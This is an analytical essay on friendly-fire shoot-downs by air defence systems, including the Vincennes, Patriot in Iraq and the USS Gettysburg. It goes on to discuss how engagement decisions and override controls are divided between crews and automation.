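On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later two missiles from the ship hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), a team led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

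The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Bandar Abbas served both military and civilian aircraft, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. During the gun battle, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep another pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell around the control room. The crew radioed that they were in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, places the ship in Iranian waters.

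The table shows the ship's recorded data alongside what people in the control room said and did. Times are local and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New track at 47 miles, with a Mode III IFF code | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
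| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer says "possible COMAIR" |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | A petty officer begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

The missiles hit at 13,500 feet. The airliner had climbed without a break since take-off, inside its assigned air corridor.

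The report of an F-14 came from a separate IFF box at the identification supervisor's position. When he selected the airliner at take-off, the box began picking up replies from the area of the airport, but it did not follow the track as the aircraft moved away. He left it there for almost 90 seconds. Layers in the atmosphere were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply he saw. That reply was in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and carried a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner itself sent only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft share. After the supervisor announced his reading, another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. Everyone could see the tag, but it did not show how weak the evidence was.

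The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console would have shown the altitude rising. He was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and by the end he was shouting. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of what is happening perceives new information as fitting that belief. Fogarty's team also thought the petty officer might have read out the shrinking range and others might have mistaken it for altitude.

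#### Who could have stopped the shot

The captain, Will Rogers, first heard of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Most of his attention was on the boats. He had put an experienced officer beside him to manage the air picture, and that officer passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. The officer later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The person who normally coordinated the ship's air defence was inexperienced, so the usual second check was also missing.

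One officer, who had watched the track climb, stood and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 tag stayed on the screen. Headquarters approved the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but it had no usable live data link and so could not check the evidence itself.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, judged the aircraft more accurately. Two sailors thought the track was an airliner, though the officer they said they told did not recall hearing it. The frigate's captain also judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, and turned his attention elsewhere. A sailor on the Sides then sent a radio warning that quoted the airliner's IFF code, so its pilot could have known that the warning was for him. The Vincennes had been addressing its warnings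 to an "unknown aircraft", identified by course and speed. The pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening to the distress frequency.

#### Whether Aegis had identified the airliner

According to a common retelling, Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew overruled it. Press reports encouraged a similar account before the inquiry came out. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* relayed leaks that blamed sailors for misreading the radar data.

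The official report supports only half of the claim. Aegis had measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude accurately, and its main IFF record held only the civilian-style Mode III code. But it had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Operators had entered the labels in its record, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The Mode III code did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft had used Mode III too.

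The system also displayed its best evidence poorly. The large screens showed a track's label, position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude as it changed. To see that, someone had to select the track and read a number on a smaller display. The tapes do not record what the captain and his two senior officers had selected, so the investigators could establish what the computer held but not everything displayed to the three men. Fogarty recommended redesigning the large screens to show altitude and looking for a way to make the IFF box follow the selected track.

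The crew therefore acted against accurate measurements, but the system had not given them a correct identification of the aircraft. An instruction to "trust the system" would have helped them judge the aircraft's altitude but not identify it.

#### The dispute over how much the errors mattered

Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computers. The senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about this. General George Crist of Central Command wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that any single correction would have changed the outcome. Without the F-14 tag, the track would still have been an assumed enemy that was flying toward the ship and not answering.

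The captain's behaviour partly supports Crist. Rogers believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it was 20 miles away, but he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar from it. He fired only after hearing that it was diving. However, he also had little distance left in which to act by then, and nobody can say what he would have done at ten miles if he had known the correct altitude and the aircraft had still not answered his warnings.

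No one was punished for the shoot-down. Fogarty recommended against any discipline and called the captain's decision prudent on the information he had. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had failed to check the altitude, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. In the first days, Crowe had passed on the crew's mistakes as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his early statements with the report and shows that he had wrongly described the aircraft as diving, outside its corridor and flying faster than it was.

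### Patriot in Iraq (2003)

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted three fratricide incidents involving Patriot during the 30-day campaign.

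#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a Patriot battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired a missile that killed both airmen.

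The false label had several causes. The software recognised missiles by their flight profile and the lack of a friendly reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had also failed. Ground staff had found it working before the engines started, and the crew had noted that the switches were set correctly. The most likely explanation was a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

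The battery could send encrypted Mode 4 IFF challenges but did not have the codes for Mode 1, the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. The battery probably lacked the codes because it was so isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which included a Tornado returning to base.

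The crew could have stopped this engagement by waiting. The board thought the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and against a real missile a pause might have killed them. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without approval from anyone outside the cabin. The people who planned the air routes had the most time to act, and could have kept returning aircraft away from the batteries' field of fire.

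American and British investigators explained the misidentification differently. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and it attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. The longer list is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a repaired transponder would have saved this Tornado, but the battery would still have treated the next aircraft on the same descent without a working transponder as a missile.

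#### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

The next day a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery without injuring anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The Defense Science Board reports that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. Each side treated the other as hostile within seconds. Firing may have saved the pilot's life. His weapon was an anti-radiation missile, the same type that the crew in Kuwait had wrongly believed it was shooting at.

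#### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 over central Iraq. The Army's board of inquiry classified its report. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is the most detailed public account. It is by John Hawley, the Army psychologist who co-wrote *The Human Side of Automation* and later studied both losses for the Army.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The system could pick a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer at battalion headquarters who oversaw the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a launch,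 but the first available launcher fired. Either he did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or he forgot what "ready" would do in that mode.

The track did not correspond to a real ballistic missile. As the interceptor approached, it switched on its own seeker, searched for a target and found White's aircraft. If Hawley is right, an IFF challenge to the track might not have helped, because the track was not an aircraft. The launch crew may not have known for some time what they had hit.

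The summary that Central Command released in December 2004 is hard to reconcile with this account. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the summary, states that two batteries mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but the summary gave no reason for the mistake. Hawley's account explains more, though it comes from one well-placed researcher and not from the board.

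The tactical director could have prevented the launch by asking what mode the batteries were in, and a battery crew could have asked whether he meant to fire. The Army board thought he could also have stopped the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The standby order was a real attempt to restore human control, but it depended on everyone remembering that the same word meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another.

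The Air Force, which had authority over the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request approval. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more missiles.

#### Two of eleven engagements

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that 18 percent of the system's engagements in the campaign were fratricides, a figure its critics often repeat. American units fired in eleven engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18.

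Two mistakes in eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent, and even that range is valid only if the engagements were repetitions of one experiment, which they were not. The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Iraq had fired twice as many and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made the rate 10 percent.

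The Defense Science Board compares the shoot-downs with the number of sorties instead. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. A pilot can use that rate to judge the risk of a flight. The 18 percent is closer to what a commander needs, since it concerns how often a launch was a mistake. A tester can't work out from either figure how often the software mislabelled a friendly aircraft, because the public figures leave out the false labels that crews noticed in time.

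The number of sorties also explains why rare errors mattered. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and about 60 batteries were watching the flights. Patriot's designers had made it largely automatic to handle heavy missile attacks, when almost everything coming toward a battery is hostile, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". The Army's own inquiry criticised people more harshly. Hawley quotes its finding that the system was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training, which led to later training reforms. But he warns against blaming the operators. Tests had exposed the classification errors years before the war, but the information did not reach the crews.

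### USS Gettysburg (2024)

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, a Navy F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft was approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its two crew members saw a missile rise from the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser in the same group. They assumed it was meant for a drone or missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking the ships. Then the cruiser's missile turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute behind them, the crew of a second F/A-18 saw another missile launch and turn their way. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

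TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. People on the Gettysburg mistook the first aircraft for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The strike group had attacked targets in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

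The ship's equipment gave the crew little help. Its IFF system had been failing on and off, sometimes showing outdated information and sometimes not matching a reply to a track. Link 16, the radio network over which friendly forces share their positions and tracks, had dropped out repeatedly in the previous days and hours. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An airborne radar aircraft that might have filled the gap was having radar trouble too.

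The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, because nobody had properly reported the fault up the chain of command. An aircraft that gave no friendly reply therefore seemed to them to have failed to answer. In 2003, neither the Tornado's crew nor the Patriot battery knew that the aircraft's transponder had failed, and the battery treated the missing reply as evidence of a missile. In both cases someone could have announced the fault, and because nobody did, the operators mistook its effects for information about the target.

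Several people could have stopped the shots. The captain decided to fire, and his team could have challenged that decision. There were calls for a ceasefire, but people ignored or did not hear them. It is unclear who made them, or whether they came before the first launch or between the first and second. Meanwhile, the carrier and the cruiser were giving the aircrews conflicting information.

The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and poor cohesion in the group. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It had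 rejoined three days before the accident and had taken no part in planning the strike on Yemen, so its crew had less chance to learn which friendly aircraft would return, and when.

The summary does not mention faulty equipment, even though Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too and that the service had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. Poor teamwork probably explains why nobody caught the mistake, but it does not explain why friendly jets looked like missiles.

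#### A stricter test for the captain

The investigators concluded that the Gettysburg's captain had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. They still held him responsible, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the incident but has not published what punishments anyone received.

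Thirty-six years earlier, Crowe had excused the captain of the Vincennes "given what was in his mind at the time". The Gettysburg investigators instead judged the Gettysburg captain's decision against all the information available to him, and added that he could have understood and reduced the equipment problems beforehand. The Vincennes decision looks worse by that standard, because the correct altitude was available on the ship and an officer could have read it in a second. Crowe's reasoning might have given the Gettysburg's captain a defence, since he apparently believed he was shooting at missiles.

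Under any rule that requires human judgment, a reviewer who asks only whether the decision was reasonable given what the officer believed will accept a bad display or a silent IFF fault as an excuse. The stricter test gives captains a reason to find out before battle which of their systems are unreliable, but it can be unfair if it punishes one person for a software fault that the whole fleet shared.

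### Comparing the errors

| Type of error | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 (2003) | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much trust in the machine | One stray IFF reading accepted without a second source | Missile symbol accepted | False missile track accepted | IFF assumed to be working |
| Too little trust in the machine | Recorded altitude ignored in favour of spoken reports | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
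| Bad data | A reply from another aircraft; other data accurate | Failed transponder, missing codes, broad criteria | Radar interference, according to Hawley | Faulty IFF and data link, reduced radar coverage |
| No time | Under four minutes in all, under one at the end | About one minute | Not published; launch was automatic | Not published; second shot about a minute after the first |
| No one speaking up | One officer did, without effect; nobody corrected the altitude | Other units barely in contact | Nobody questioned the order | Weak backup on board; ceasefire calls ignored or unheard |

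"Too little trust" only loosely describes what happened on the Vincennes. The officer beside the captain never looked at the computer's altitude reading because he trusted the people who were shouting, whereas someone with algorithm aversion would have considered the reading and rejected it. The practical danger is the same either way. A single remedy is hard to find because an order to believe the console would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Tornado battery's error more likely.

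Lack of time contributed to most of these decisions, but more time would have helped in some cases more than in others. For the battery that shot down the Tornado, a short delay alone might have been enough to correct the label. The captain of the Vincennes did wait, while the aircraft closed from 20 miles to 10. The altitudes he heard were correct until about 15 miles, but later reports described a descent that was not happening. He needed someone to check those reports against a screen, which would have taken a second or two.

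The Tornado and the Navy jets in the Red Sea were also harder to identify because they were heading home. Air defences stand close to the bases and carriers they protect, so a returning aircraft flies toward the defenders and descends, much as an attacking missile would. Planners know about these flights hours in advance, so a protected return route or a shared landing schedule could remove some of the ambiguity before an air defence crew has to decide in a minute whether to fire.

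### Accidents with a person at the trigger

In most of these cases, people chose to fire. The captain of the Vincennes turned a key to fire, the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado decided to launch, and the captain of the Gettysburg decided to shoot. Only the F/A-18 in 2003 was shot down by a missile that no one had meant to launch. The other launches would have satisfied a rule requiring a human in the loop, so the rule would not have prevented them.

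More recent losses suggest the same pattern, though the evidence is thinner. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, early in the war with Iran. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service data that list all three as lost to friendly fire. *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who attribute the incident to Kuwaiti forces. The shooter was reportedly a piloted fighter, not a missile battery, but no final official finding on the cause appears to be public.

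On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary investigation attributes the loss of the jet to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

Investigators of the Kuwait losses would need to establish whether the pilot who fired had seen the F-15Es or only a track on a screen. A pilot close enough to recognise an aircraft has evidence that a Patriot crew lacks, but a pilot relying on the label of a distant radar contact has no better grounds to hold fire than the crew that shot down the Tornado had.

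## Dividing decisions between crew and machine, and building the override

The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question their software's label. Engineers had decided years earlier that the software would apply the label and a person would fire. US rules require a design that allows appropriate human judgment, but designers still have to work out which steps people perform and how people can stop the steps the machine performs.

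### Levels of automation and their critics

Engineers call this problem function allocation. Hawley and colleagues trace it to Paul Fitts, who in 1951 compared the strengths of people and machines and proposed giving each task to whichever did it better. By 1970 Alphonse Chapanis favoured automating anything a machine could do. That leaves people with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate, and those tasks can make a bad job. The operator may have too little to do, and vigilance studies suggest that even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. The tasks may also be disconnected. An officer who only clears radar faults and presses the fire button never follows a track from detection to launch, and so has little basis for judging whether to fire.

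The best-known description of the stages between manual and automatic control came from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people could operate undersea vehicles from a distance with varying help from a computer. Applied to choosing a launcher and firing it, the ten levels of their scale look like this:

1. The software gives no help.
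2. It lists every available launcher.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It fires that launcher if the operator approves.
6. It fires unless the operator vetoes the launch within a set time.
7. It fires and then always informs the operator.
8. It fires and informs the operator only if asked.
9. It fires and informs the operator only if its own rules call for it.
10. It fires and ignores the operator.

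Levels 5 and 6 correspond to a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

A single level of automation poorly describes a weapon that automates some steps more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore assign separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A Patriot battery with automatic identification and semi-automatic engagement is highly automated in analysis but needs approval before it acts. If identification were manual, the level for firing would stay the same, but the operator would know far more about the target when pressing the button.

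The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) criticised the US armed services for turning such scales into development plans, with each level a harder milestone than the last. The board's task force argued that Sheridan had meant only to describe how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment. A mission involves many functions at once, and the division of work between person and computer in each can change from minute to minute. Programmers who aim for the next level also tend to neglect the displays that let operators confirm what the system is doing, and the services then need extra people to make up for this.

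Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, add that the levels do not always run from low to high. They distinguish a machine's ability to do a job unaided from its freedom to act without outside control. A battery that fires automatically but recognises aircraft poorly has a lot of freedom and little ability, and a single level cannot describe both. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in simulators, agree with another researcher that such models may not describe how people behave in complex systems, so the models' predictions are often wrong.

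These objections are strong against using the scale to plan or predict, but weaker against using it as a vocabulary. "Level 6" is a quick way to say that the operator has a veto. As a contract requirement it would be nearly useless, because it does not specify whether the operator has two seconds or 40 to use the veto. New scales still appear, such as the five levels proposed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, though that paper treats autonomy as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is.

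### Assigning the steps of an engagement

Designers are rarely free to choose how to divide every function between crew and machine. Hawley and colleagues cite an account of real projects in which management assigns some functions to the machine in advance and performance requirements determine who does others. In air defence, nobody can calculate an intercept by hand in a few seconds, so the machine has to do it. Designers have most of their freedom in deciding who identifies targets and who gives permission to fire.

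The table gives one reasonable division for a battery that defends an airfield near a city.

| Step | Function | Machine's part | Crew's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Gathering | All of it | Choose the radar sector beforehand |
| Identify | Analysing | Propose a label and show the evidence | Settle doubtful cases |
| Rank threats | Analysing | Calculate time and place of impact | Set priorities beforehand, reorder if necessary |
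| Assign a launcher | Deciding | Choose the best-placed one | Exclude launchers, for example to save missiles |
| Permit the engagement | Deciding | Check the track against the commander's limits | Approve or veto |
| Launch and guide | Acting | All of it | Abort if possible |
| Assess the result | Gathering and analysing | Propose "hit" or "miss" | Decide whether to fire again |

For each row, the designer can ask the questions Parasuraman and colleagues recommend for any function: how reliable the automation is, what happens if it fails, and how it will affect the operator's workload, attention and skill. They were willing to keep people active in the process even if that somewhat reduced theoretical performance. Automatic launcher assignment is easy to justify because a poor choice usually wastes a missile, but automatic identification is harder to justify because a wrong label can kill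 an aircrew.

Sheridan also distinguished sharing control from trading it. People and machines share control when they handle different parts of the job at the same time, as in the table. They trade it when one takes over from the other, as when a Patriot operator switches to automatic mode. Unlike sharing, trading requires everyone to keep track of who has control. A console can help by showing whether a person or the machine currently controls each step, so that an officer arriving mid-battle does not have to infer it from the name of a mode.

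### A time budget

Whether the crew can do its part depends on how much time it has. In an example with invented figures, a threat appears 25 km from the battery and flies straight toward it at 280 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The battery must hit the threat before it comes within 5 km.

The threat covers those 20 km in about 71 seconds. An interceptor that averages 700 metres per second needs about 7 seconds to fly 5 km, so it must launch by about 64 seconds. The launcher takes 4 seconds to respond, so someone must give the order by about 60 seconds. The radar needs the first 15 seconds to build a track good enough to judge, which leaves about 45 seconds for one decision, or about 11 seconds each if four threats arrive together and one officer takes them in turn.

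The 45 seconds depends heavily on the assumptions. If the threat flew twice as fast, less than 10 seconds would remain. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds about 3.6 seconds, so a better radar position might help human judgment more than a rewritten firing procedure.

The method of fire also affects how long the crew has to decide. If the crew wants to fire one missile, spend 5 seconds checking the result and reconsidering, and still have time for another, the first interception has to happen farther out, at about 9.5 km, and the crew must order it by about 38 seconds. That cuts the time to decide on the first shot from 45 seconds to about 23.

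### Approval, veto and judgment in advance

Eleven seconds is close to the time people need for a simple classification. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), volunteers took between 9 and 15 seconds to classify one object on a simulated radar screen. At 12 seconds each, four threats would take 48 seconds, slightly more than the budget allows. Requiring the officer to approve each shot would therefore be possible in theory, but would leave no time to send another IFF query, ask a colleague or recover from a mistake.

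Under approval the battery does not fire at a track that nobody gets round to examining, and under veto it does. Which default is better depends on how likely such a track is to be friendly and on how bad each mistake would be. If $p$ is the chance that it is friendly, $F$ the harm from shooting down a friendly aircraft and $H$ the harm from letting an attacker through, firing by default does less harm on average only when

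$$p < \frac{H}{H+F}$$

If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the battery should fire by default only when the chance that the target is friendly is below 10 percent. Nobody can put exact numbers on such harms, but the calculation shows why one default setting can't suit all conditions. In a mass missile raid at night over closed airspace, the chance that a target is friendly may be tiny. Over Iraq in 2003, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, keeping that chance low was much harder.

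A veto also needs a sensible countdown. If the software fires 5 seconds after it has a good track, the operator loses 40 seconds of decision time that the threat's distance would have allowed. Waiting until the last useful moment gives the operator that time but leaves none for a second shot. A designer could have the software fire early at clear threats and wait longer on doubtful ones.

The commander can make many of the judgments before any threat appears. Suppose the commander spends the afternoon studying the airline timetable and the list of returning friendly flights, then permits automatic fire, subject to veto, for one hour, only in the northern sector, and only at objects that are faster and descending more steeply than any expected aircraft. Anything else requires approval. If three of the four threats fall within those limits, the officer can spend nearly all of the 45 seconds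 on the fourth. The limit on area has a basis in existing doctrine. The American military's *Joint Publication 3-01* defines weapon engagement zones, which are blocks of airspace where responsibility for engaging threats is normally assigned to a particular kind of weapon.

Such limits can fail. A delayed airliner may enter the sector after the commander has checked the timetable, so the limits should expire soon, after which the battery should require approval again. A limit on target type also depends on how well the software recognizes that type. A rule based on measured speed and altitude is easier to check than one that refers to "ballistic missiles", though even that rule would not exclude a false track created by radar interference. A commander who sets wide limits to avoid being interrupted has exercised very little judgment, regardless of what is recorded in the log.

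*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they study many outputs and redesign or retrain the system. When a threat leaves only 2 or 3 seconds, real-time oversight is mostly impossible, and people have to control the weapon through its limits and recognition criteria. An engineer with a week could have narrowed the criteria that caused a landing Tornado jet to be classified as a missile.

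### Forms of override

An override is any way for an operator to refuse, stop or reverse an action. The times in the table come from the example of a single threat and a launch at the last useful moment.

| Override | If the operator does nothing | Last useful moment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding consent | No launch | Before pressing the button, at 60 seconds or earlier | Approval becomes a reflex, or an attacker gets through while the operator hesitates |
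| Veto | Launch | The end of the countdown, at 60 seconds or earlier | The operator is busy with another track |
| Hold-fire order | The unit continues under its existing orders | Before launch, or before the hit if the unit can abort | Nobody hears it, or the crew applies it to the wrong track |
| Aborting a missile in flight | The missile continues | Shortly before the hit at 71 seconds | The radio link drops, or the missile has no abort function |
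| Changing mode | The current mode continues | Before the software commits to the next launch | A launch already under way continues, or the crew misunderstands the new mode |
| Shutting down | The system keeps running | Before launch | Missiles in flight lose guidance, and the airfield has no defence during the restart |

According to Gaube and colleagues, a person who intervenes must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. When people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, oversight creates an illusion of human control. Several rows of the table could produce that illusion. In this example the interceptor flies for only 7 seconds, so an abort button that looks reassuring at an inspection would give the officer only that long to receive new evidence, believe it, find the right missile and press the button.

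The abort is more useful after an early launch. If the crew fires as soon as the track is ready, the interceptor meets the threat about 14 km out after a flight of roughly 20 seconds. People could keep checking the target during the flight, and firing early also preserves the chance of a second shot. But a friendly aircraft's survival would then depend on a radio link and a destruct command working the first time. That risk would outweigh the benefits for a crew that was likely to abort many of its shots, and designers should not offer the abort as a substitute for checking the target before launch.

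Changing the mode affects every track at once, so it suits a general loss of confidence in the software but is a clumsy way to save one aircraft during a missile attack. A hold on that single track, like Patriot's "engage hold", is usually better. To avoid a mix-up like the one Hawley describes in the loss of the F/A-18, a control should have the same effect in every mode, or at least show its effect before the operator confirms it.

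Shutting the system down is the option most likely to do unexpected damage. A battery that guides its missiles by radio may lose control of those already in flight when it loses power, leaving them to fly on unguided. A safer "stop" control would block new launches but keep the radar, display and guidance running, so the crew could still see the aircraft they were worried about.

### Lost communications

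If the supervisor sits away from the weapon, the designer must decide what the battery does when the link fails. The console and the battery can exchange a short signal every second. The battery can switch to a preset state after missing, say, three signals in a row, but choosing that state is the difficult part.

An enemy with a jammer can cut a battery off from its supervisor, which disarms the battery if it is set to stop firing and leaves it unsupervised if it is set to continue. Under Directive 3000.09 an autonomous weapon may continue within its limits on time and area, so those limits become the only human control left. One compromise is to let a cut-off battery fire for only a few minutes, and only at objects that directly threaten it or the airfield. That would still have done little to protect the Tornado, which the software took for a missile heading straight at the battery. A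 crewed battery has a better fallback, because the people on site can take over approving each shot if they have been following the air picture.

Links can also fail in one direction. The supervisor may still receive pictures from the battery after it has stopped receiving commands, and a normal-looking screen would hide the problem. Because a button that changes colour when pressed shows only that someone pressed it, the console should report separately that it has sent a stop command, that the battery has received it and that the launcher has carried it out.

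### Falling back to manual control

People who have been watching a machine are badly placed to take manual control when its software fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a study of 30 people running a simulated control task, compared ways of dividing the work between person and machine and then made the automation fail. Automating the execution of decisions helped performance most while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had no part in carrying out the task recovered worse.

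An air defence crew would have the same trouble with much less time. If the identification software failed 40 seconds after detection, a crew that had been labelling some tracks itself might manage, but one that had only watched symbols change colour would have 20 seconds to decide which labels it still believed. Hawley and colleagues also report a concern that automation can mask its own decline by compensating for a fault until it no longer can. They relay the advice that a system should clearly signal that it is drifting toward failure rather than degrade gracefully, because a gradual decline is harder for the person monitoring it to notice.

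Fallback to manual control works better one function at a time. The crew can take back identification while the machine continues to track, calculate intercepts and guide missiles. Switching the whole battery to manual would give the crew the calculations people are worst at, just when they need to concentrate on deciding what the object is. The designer should also state how much work the crew can handle in each fallback, such as three tracks a minute, so that the commander knows when the crew can no longer keep up and when he or she must narrow the sector or ask another unit for help.

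### Overriding a superior or another unit

A sensible rule is to let few people start an engagement and many people stop one. In a Patriot unit, a higher commander typically gives the order to engage an aircraft, but the crew in the cabin has the closest view of the track. Under this rule, an operator ordered to fire could refuse if the IFF reply changed from "none" to "friendly" before launch, and would report the reason afterwards.

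Commanders fairly object that if any frightened or mistaken crew member can stop a shot, one error may lead to the loss of the airfield, and an enemy who breaks into the network could stop every shot. A short hold partly addresses this. A crew member's stop might freeze one engagement for 5 seconds and show the reason to the commander, who could then confirm the stop or lift it. The hold has to fit within the time available to fire. When 45 seconds remain, a 5-second hold makes little difference, but at the last useful moment it has the same effect as refusing the shot.

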